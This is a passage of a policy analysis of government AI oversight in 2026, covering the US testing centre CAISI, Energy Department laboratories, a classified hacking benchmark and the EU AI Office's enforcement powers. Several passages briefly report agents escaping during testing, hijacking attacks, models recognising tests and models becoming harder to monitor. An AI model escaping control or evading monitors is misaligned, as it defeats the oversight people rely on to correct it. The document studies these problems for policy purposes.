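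Chris Fall replaced Burns and was still in charge in July, but he resigned after a few months. By 8 November the centre had no permanent head and the head of NIST was also running it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. AISI also lost two directors in about a year, but both moved to other senior government jobs and were promptly replaced.

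### What the White House stopped

In May, on instructions from the White House, the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The removal hid very little, since Microsoft's blog post *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* described the company's own agreement.

The next restriction was more serious. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies a larger role in testing AI models. The following week, Hindustan Times reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. CAISI continued testing models for the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to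 preserve CAISI's power.

The halt in publishing can't have been both complete and permanent. CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. Six days later it published a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and updated it on 12 August. Yet in November the Associated Press was still reporting that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

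Officials most likely stopped all the assessments in June and allowed those of Chinese models again within about six weeks. The original report described the halt as temporary. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish again. One of his main arguments was that its reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The instruction itself is not public, so the halt may never have covered Chinese models, though Budd evidently thought it did.

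As of early June, the last full reports on American models in NIST's list of the centre's work were those on Sonnet and o1 from 2024. The centre therefore had no regular series of public reports on American models before the halt, but the halt made starting one less likely just as the best American models were becoming much better at hacking. NIST's news pages show no assessment of any model after Kimi K3, but those pages are incomplete, so this is only weak evidence of a second halt.

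### What the July reports added

The GLM-5.2 assessment shows what the public would lose if these reports stopped altogether. Z.ai had claimed that its model was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI checked this with a test in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language. The test is private, so developers can't train their models on its questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

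CAISI also combines many tests into one score per model. If models A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, then on a given task

$$\frac{\text{odds that A succeeds}}{\text{odds that B succeeds}} = 10^{(s_A - s_B)/400}.$$

If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds, or a 91% chance. On this scale GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking it was about level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI had put the American lead at roughly eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 that spring, so the gap may have narrowed, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

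Some of the findings were good for Z.ai. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, whereas DeepSeek's agents had been easy to hijack a year earlier. CAISI also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But the model did not refuse to help develop an attack in any of the ten tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. If CAISI were bending its results to suit Lutnick's claims of American dominance, it would probably have left out the favourable findings.

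CAISI and AISI were quicker with Kimi K3, publishing their first results a week after its release and four days before Moonshot AI planned to make its parameters public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed AISI's simulated company attack, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment gave companies with weak defences a few days' warning that attackers would soon have a free model that sometimes succeeds against networks like theirs, but it could not stop the release.

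### The Mythos and Fable decision

In mid-June the administration forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A government would want its own technical advice before such a decision, and CAISI was in a position to give it.

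Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. NIST's pages list no report on that test, so outsiders can't tell which abilities CAISI measured or whether its results supported the restriction.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but several powerful people fought over it, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Politico, as relayed by Transformer, listed seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of whom worked at CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while an official at the National Economic Council pushed for terms that industry would like better.

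Transformer concluded that CAISI's tests had little influence on the outcome. This is probably right, though private advice can matter without the public knowing about it. Transformer also noted that Anthropic's safety report on the two models lists several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. That is weaker evidence, because CAISI may have looked for other things or kept its findings secret.

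This is close to the failure Whittlestone and Clark feared, except that officials did act, apparently without using the measurements much. CAISI probably added almost no value to this one decision.

CAISI could have helped answer whether foreign users would simply switch to an equally dangerous model, but the public learned its findings a month after the decision. GLM-5.2 came out a day after the restriction, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. CAISI later compared it with Mythos Preview, an older Anthropic model, on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser weaknesses into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. So foreign hackers who lost access to Anthropic's best models could not download an equivalent, which counts in the restriction's favour.

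Most foreign customers are not hackers, however, and many could do their work with GLM-5.2. Five Democratic senators argued on 3 August that the government's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" would drive companies towards Chinese models. OpenAI had also limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. The senators wanted Congress to set out a public process in law, so that companies would know in advance what could lead the government to restrict a model.

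### A second new name

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST last changed its AI topic page, *Super intelligence*, the next day. By 12 October the press was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre was probably renamed on 30 September or within the following two weeks, almost certainly because of the order. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office for the same reason, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

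The order defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. Researchers reserve the term for AI that does not exist yet. CAISSI's tasks hardly changed, though its new name suggests it prepares for such systems.

The confusion could still do some harm. If officials use the same term for a mapping program and a system that might escape human control, they will find it harder to explain why the second needs special attention.

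### Chemistry questions

CAISSI continued to publish some work under its new name. Its largest new test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses. The two had agreed to work together in February 2025, before the first renaming, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the results.

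Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts selected the questions, evaluators with doctorates reviewed them, and Scale keeps them private.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, even when a model identified that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

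DualChem does not directly measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with other tools. To measure that, researchers would have to give people a task and compare those who had the model with those who had only a search engine. A model that answers 67% of the questions correctly might give a beginner a lot of help or very little, depending on which steps it gets wrong. Scale hopes to build similar tests for other parts of government, so it has a commercial interest in presenting this one as a success.

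CAISSI also issued guidance in October on how to prepare for and respond to incidents during AI training and testing, according to NIST.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, carried a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

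By 8 November the arrangement seemed less formal. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting makes it harder for Congress to find out who gave an instruction and whether CAISSI's experts objected.

Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings to please AI companies. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, had already argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a result, but it has restricted publication of CAISSI's reports. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that Cairncross's office also declined to release key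 documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for information.

Officials may have good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer could help an attacker, and developers may share more if they trust testers to keep quiet. But the July assessments contain scores and general descriptions, which would be of little use to a hacker.

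One argument for moving CAISI closer to the White House is that it had expertise but was largely absent when senior officials decided what to do about Mythos. Being closer might have changed that. The move could also bring more money. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, but its annual allocation was still $10 million in November.

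AISI's experience suggests that a technical body can work closely with a head of government and still speak publicly. It kept publishing after it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and Burnham asked it to release its directors' warning to him. CAISSI, however, has moved towards the White House without a permanent director or an assured right to publish. Its advice may now reach the president's staff more easily, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the staff had ignored it.

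Secrecy also raises the risk of false reassurance. If officials tell the public that the government has checked a model but keep the test secret, independent researchers can't point out that it was too easy or that the model might have recognised it as a test.

### Writing the centre into law

Congress could make CAISSI harder to sideline by giving it legal duties. The main attempt is a bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California. The House Science Committee's draft of 16 June, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), addresses some of the year's problems better than others.

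| Problem in 2026 | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| The White House removed a director after four days | Require the commerce secretary to appoint a qualified director, with no protection from dismissal |
| Officials halted model assessments | Let the director publish assessments, without requiring it |
| CAISI had little part in the Mythos decision | Include the director in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies |
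| An executive order led to a new name | Fix the name in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation |

The guaranteed place in White House discussions is probably the most valuable change. The director could also send findings to the National Security Council without going through the Commerce Department. The right to publish is weaker than it looks, because an administration that disliked a director's reports could appoint a new director who would choose not to write any.

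The bill would also bar the centre from publishing information from a developer without that developer's consent, and no level of government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. These protections should make developers more willing to cooperate. But if alignment is very hard and the centre finds the first clear sign of it in a company's records, regulators could not use those records against the company. The rules would also make it easier for the centre to publish assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without their developers' help, than of unreleased American ones.

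The bill names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as dangers to test for. It allows work on other risks and mentions standards for understanding how models work internally, but it does not name loss of control. It would expire after five years, so it could protect the centre through one change of president but perhaps not two.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June as H.R. 9363. It would authorise $20 million a year, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise this to $100 million. The bill is not known to have advanced further. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

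Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Leading AI companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. In July Transformer reported that nobody had yet introduced the bill, and that it had almost no chance in this Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately, and Congress could return to the section on the centre and audits now that the November elections are over.

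## National laboratories and classified testing in the United States

CAISI, a small unit inside a standards agency, depends on a small annual allocation and the goodwill of the White House. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, which began with the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb and now employ about 15,000 scientists. Some of these scientists have tested AI models for dangers that most testers can't judge because they aren't allowed to see the relevant classified information. If the American government wants its AI expertise to outlast a change of president, the laboratories may be a better place to keep it than CAISI.

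### Why some tests have to be secret

If a model gives a detailed and confident answer about how to design part of a nuclear weapon, testers need to find out whether the answer is correct. A correct answer would be a serious problem for the model's developer, while a wrong one might only waste a bomb-maker's time. Checking the answer requires knowledge that is often classified. An AI company can hire chemists or hackers to grade a model's answers in their own fields, but a physicist without a security clearance can often judge only whether a nuclear answer sounds plausible.

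The marks are sensitive too, because publishing the answers the government considers correct would disclose the secrets. The questions can also reveal which steps experts find difficult. These are much better reasons for secrecy than any that apply to CAISI's general scores for Chinese models.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts worked in a top secret computing environment and tried to make the model reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such a setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. In its later account of the work, Anthropic did not disclose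 how much the models knew, which is understandable but leaves outsiders unable to judge how serious the danger was.

### A filter for nuclear questions

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that someone is asking about building a weapon rather than about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. This was probably the most valuable step, because it let the company benefit from knowledge it couldn't be given directly.

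Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The company announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these, starting from examples from the NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

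In this test, Anthropic reported, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and did not flag any harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures are enough to work out what the test contained. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were harmful, then all the errors came from the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

$$0.052\,h = 0.038, \qquad h \approx 0.73.$$

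Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful. If the test used roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Wrongly flagging none of those 80 is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in eleven chance of the same result.

A small error rate matters because real attempts to build a bomb are very rare. Let $r$ be the share of nuclear conversations that are harmful and $f$ the share of harmless ones that the classifier flags. The share of flagged conversations that are really harmful is

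$$\frac{0.948\,r}{0.948\,r + f(1-r)}.$$

If one nuclear conversation in a thousand is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 9% of the conversations it flags would be harmful. Anthropic has given no figure for either rate in real use, so this example only illustrates how a classifier can do very well in a test and still produce mostly false alarms.

The classifier did raise some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. Following a quick filter with a more careful check is sensible, but the second check can't catch anything the filter missed.

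The classifier also flagged alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running, which is a fair sign that it works outside the original test. A government weapons programme would be harder to catch, however, because it could split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in a successful safety product. Even so, the government's contribution is unusually easy to identify, because Anthropic couldn't have written the NNSA's list by itself, whereas another tester might have found the hacking weaknesses that AISI and CAISI reported. Anthropic also promised to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could build similar filters. The benefit doesn't depend much on how hard alignment is, but the classifier can't show whether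 a model has aims of its own.

### Sharing experts between agencies

Because a small testing centre can't employ specialists in every possible danger, US AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to draw on specialists from other agencies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. They agreed to develop tests and assess risks together in areas including nuclear and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons.

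The arrangement makes good use of what each side has. According to slides from NIST (2026), CAISI's agreements with developers gave it early access to models and waived the normal terms of service, so testers could lawfully try to break a model's safeguards. The laboratories had people who could tell whether the resulting answers were dangerous. In the same slides, CAISI described its own national security tests as covering hacking, chemistry and biology. It did not list nuclear weapons, presumably because the Energy Department was better placed to test for them.

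TRAINS continued after the change of president and the centre's first renaming, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Its findings go mainly to other national security officials. Sharing them should help the government understand dangerous uses of AI, but the public can't tell how many tests the taskforce has done or whether they changed anything.

### Testing AI or using it

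The laboratories also use AI for their own research, which is easy to confuse with work on AI safety. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, share the machine. They planned to use it to study how plutonium ages and to develop safeguards against biological threats, among other things. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* described the purpose as research for the nuclear weapons stockpile.

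The laboratories gain some expertise from working with AI models. Los Alamos had already worked with OpenAI on AI safety, and a scientist who uses a model every day on a problem she understands will learn where it fails. OpenAI also asks laboratory scientists to test models on specialised problems and give structured feedback, but it uses that feedback to develop future systems, so the same work can make models more capable.

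The Genesis Mission is further from safety research. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy aims to double the productivity of American science, according to its *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). To do this, it has to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It also has to review which laboratories have robots that could run experiments directed by an AI system.

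Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires cybersecurity, vetting of users and protection of classified data. It does not tell the Energy Department to test whether the new agents are aligned or whether they could help someone build a weapon. The energy secretary must report every year on matters such as computing, scientific results and partnerships with companies, but not on dangerous behaviour by the models.

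NIST joined the Genesis Mission in August 2026. It is contributing through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026), so its joining did not bring CAISI's testers into the project. By autumn the mission involved 15 federal agencies.

A smaller project at Livermore has more to do with safety. In April 2026 the laboratory and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office opened Mjölnir, a testbed where power companies and others can upload an AI model and attack it. Users can measure how easily someone could manipulate the model or make it leak data, then compare it with alternatives, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. These tests could keep an electricity company from installing a system that is easy to hijack, but they won't reveal whether a frontier model is hiding its aims.

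| Programme | Main work | Safety expertise it builds |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic | Test models' nuclear knowledge and detect misuse | Substantial, but only on nuclear weapons |
| TRAINS | Share experts and tests between agencies | Substantial, mainly on misuse |
| Mjölnir | Attack models that energy companies might use | Some, on the security of models |
| OpenAI's models on Venado | Research on weapons and other security problems | A little, through experience and feedback |
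| Genesis Mission | Speed up science with AI | Very little so far |

The two largest efforts, at the bottom of the table, mostly apply AI to science. If alignment is easy, this is probably a good use of public money. If alignment is very hard, agents that automate research and direct robotic laboratories could add to the danger, and the government would be building them without an equally serious effort to test them.

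### The order of 2 June 2026

The executive order that preceded the halt in CAISI's reports also created a system for classified testing that deals only with hacking. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave separate tasks to the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and a joint task to both of them and the NSA.

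The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI models can now find such flaws much faster than people can fix them, so someone has to verify them, rank them by urgency and distribute the repairs. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, also had 30 days to issue binding instructions for protecting civilian government systems. It was also to help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive AI tools.

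All three bodies then had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking ability and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

The last part of the system is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is likely to qualify. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise a compulsory licence.

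Thirty days is long enough to run a test like AISI's hardest cyber range but not to build one, so the agencies will have to prepare their tests well before a model arrives. The order requires them only to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, and doesn't mention CAISI or the Energy Department. Leaving out the Energy Department is reasonable for a test of hacking, but CAISI had already been testing models for hacking ability.

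*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the voluntary framework by early August. Many of the details remained confidential, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to every model on the market, but he did not reveal which companies were taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

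The White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This exception is strange because testing before release matters more for open-weight models. If a test finds a problem after release, a company can still fix or withdraw a closed model, but not an open-weight one.

The programme is also less voluntary than it sounds. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, pointed out that a company can decline to hand over a model but can't decline the NSA's label. The company also can't see or contest the benchmark behind the label. The label alone imposes no obligations, but about two weeks after signing the order, the administration forced Anthropic to cut off its foreign users, so developers have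 good reason to worry about how officials might use an unfavourable finding.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. This is a serious problem because even good testers make mistakes. Outsiders know about AISI's set-up error on its hardest range and the conflicting scores for o1 only because the institutes published them. Errors like these could last for years in a classified benchmark.

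Liu proposes that research centres with long-term federal funding, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have staff who can handle classified information, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Several already work for the agencies that run the benchmark, so they wouldn't be fully independent, but a second team with clearances would be much better than none. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would reveal nothing about the tests.

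### Are laboratories a more durable home?

The best evidence that the laboratories will last is how Congress treats their budget. The Energy Department's Office of Science, which pays for much of their research, received $8.25 billion for the 2026 financial year, more than 800 times CAISSI's $10 million. Trump asked for 13% less for 2027, but the House spending bill included a 3% increase, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

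Those figures are less reassuring for a new AI safety team. Trump's request would have moved $1.2 billion, more than the whole apparent cut, from the Office of Science to a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The House bill protected the laboratories' established science but gave the new office no money, and an AI safety team would also be a new unit.

Staff at the laboratories are better protected than those at CAISI. Outside organisations run most of the laboratories under multi-year contracts. The government owns Los Alamos, for example, but a company, Triad National Security, manages it. A president would find it harder to remove a team leader there than a head of CAISI such as Burns. Many of the scientists already have clearances, and they can expect longer careers than AISI's researchers on 24-month appointments.

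The national laboratories also have support in both parties. The office of Senator Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, argued in its *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023) that the Energy Department had the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency. Luján is not a neutral judge, since Los Alamos is in his state, though his bill would have had NIST and the department build AI testing facilities together. The NNSA's work with Anthropic began under Biden and continued under Trump, when it produced its classifier.

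But long contracts protect a laboratory's staff and buildings much better than they protect any particular line of research, and its priorities can change completely. Trump redirected much of the Energy Department's AI work towards the Genesis Mission with a single order. Los Alamos now lists even its 2025 announcement about OpenAI under the topic "Super Intelligence", in line with the president's new vocabulary.

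The laboratories' main aim is also to build things. In 2023, when Congress was looking for a response to the rapid progress of AI, the laboratories pitched a programme to develop AI for science and security that could have cost billions of dollars (Taylor, 2023, *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*). According to GovCIO Media's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wants AI companies to be "free to move fast" and form partnerships with the laboratories. OpenAI's models already have hundreds of uses across the laboratories. Testers may hesitate to report that a product is unsafe if their colleagues depend on it and the Energy Secretary wants it to spread quickly.

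Even when expertise lasts, secrecy makes it less useful. Anyone can use AISI's Inspect software, but only people with the right clearance could continue a classified test. Independent researchers couldn't build on that test, which matters because alignment research depends on many groups checking each other's ideas.

The biggest limitation is the laboratories' subject matter, since knowing how plutonium behaves doesn't help anyone work out whether a model is concealing its aims. Some laboratory researchers study such problems. One of them, Begoli, said at the event where Wright spoke that nobody fully understands how AI models make decisions, and that safe deployment requires understanding the models' vulnerabilities first. But the best-documented work at the laboratories concerns weapons, infrastructure and science, so their durability mostly protects expertise on misuse.

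The national laboratories could still help with alignment by lending their facilities. AISI's accident in July 2026 happened because capable agents had access to the open internet. The laboratories already have isolated networks in guarded buildings, where researchers could much more safely study a model that might try to escape.

### Should the centre move?

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have come closest to proposing that American AI testing move to the Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a programme there to assess risks to national security, civil liberties and workers, according to FedScoop. Developers would have to submit information about their products first. The bill would not move CAISI itself, but a compulsory programme in a much better-funded department would probably take over its most important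 work.

Transformer described CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical experts in Washington, but noted that nobody in government or at the AI companies had any legal duty to listen to them. Moving them to the Energy Department would give them better computers and more cleared colleagues, but officials could still ignore them unless Congress also gave them new powers.

A move would also have drawbacks. Some staff might leave, and the centre would have to renegotiate its agreements with developers. It would also become a tiny part of a department that builds nuclear weapons, where its budget would be easy to overlook. NIST has less experience handling secrets but a longer record of publishing measurements that companies and other governments use.

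IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo that the Federation of American Scientists also published, would instead keep the centre within NIST and expand it under the name "CAISI+". It would give the centre its own small, highly secure computing cluster and formal access to secure rooms and computers at the Energy and Defense departments. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests that the Commerce Department sponsor a new laboratory, which could have the flexibility that federal agencies lack. However, a new laboratory would take years to build, and its supporters would have to win the kind of political backing that the existing ones have had since the 1940s.

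Borrowing secure facilities looks like the best option for the next few years. The centre would keep its agreements and its ability to publish ordinary results, while cleared experts handled the questions that need secrecy. TRAINS already provides much of the cooperation, so the government would mainly need to guarantee access and pay for it. In his June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd also asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

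Kratsios may soon have more control over the centre. According to MeriTalk, he told lawmakers that it should narrow its focus to standards because that is what NIST does well. The NSA would then test models for hacking ability and the NNSA would test them for nuclear knowledge, but no agency would have clear responsibility for loss of control.

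## The European AI Office: technical staff with legal powers

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce several risks of large-scale harm, including AI that escapes human control. A single body, the European AI Office, enforces those rules. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU passed the law first and then had to find people who could apply it, whereas Britain and the United States hired testers first and left most of the legal questions for later.

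### Who does the technical work

The Office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which met for the first time shortly before enforcement began. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and control of AI systems, to advise on model testing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives these details but no figure for the Office's own technical staff, which makes it hard to compare the Office with AISI, which has 100 or more.

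The Office also uses outside contractors, and its call for tenders on AI safety included a separate contract for evaluating AI agents, according to the European Commission. Contractors supply scarce skills quickly, but they may take what they learn with them when the contract ends, and some may want work from the companies they test. An advisory panel can judge whether a developer's tests were sensible, but it can't replace staff who run tests every week.

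Three campaign groups, joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, think the Office depends too much on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, they argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

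### What the Office can do

Developers have had legal duties since August 2025, such as telling the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. For the first year the Office could only discuss compliance with them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to:

- request information and documents
- demand access to a model to evaluate it
- require a developer to reduce a risk
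- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). For a company with turnover $T$, that is

$$\max(€15\text{ million},\ 0.03\,T),$$

so the percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. That is a lot of money, but a company that expects its next model to earn far more might accept the risk. Losing the European market would probably worry it more.

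The European Commission still says it prefers technical talks and would use its formal powers when talks are not enough. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, adds that the Office may evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient. The Office is therefore likely to start by reviewing documents and test a model only if they are inadequate, whereas AISI starts by testing the model.

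### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests within a month of getting its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. His date is probably more accurate, because his firm represents AI developers and saw the process from their side.

One set of requests concerned security, independent testing and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

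It is less clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, with possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers. But Mätzler reports that the Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company need not reply to a "simple" request about an AI system, but the rules for general-purpose models don't seem to make that exception. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the largest companies had answered, so the question has not had to be settled for them.

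The Office did not learn enough about the summer's accidents from those answers. Officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission privately before making the accidents public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. The answer matters a great deal if alignment is hard, but a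 company is not the ideal source for it.

By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Three months is not slow for a regulator, but AISI had estimated that the best models' time horizon for hacking doubles in less than five months.

The law may also have a gap. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the Act applies fully only after release, the Office will have the least authority before release, when all the summer's known accidents happened.

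### What a company can keep to itself

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | The company can refuse | The Office can demand it, though lawyers dispute how far the Act covers testing |
| Internal safety records | The company can refuse | The company must supply what the Office needs to check compliance |
| Serious incidents | No general duty to report | The company must report them |
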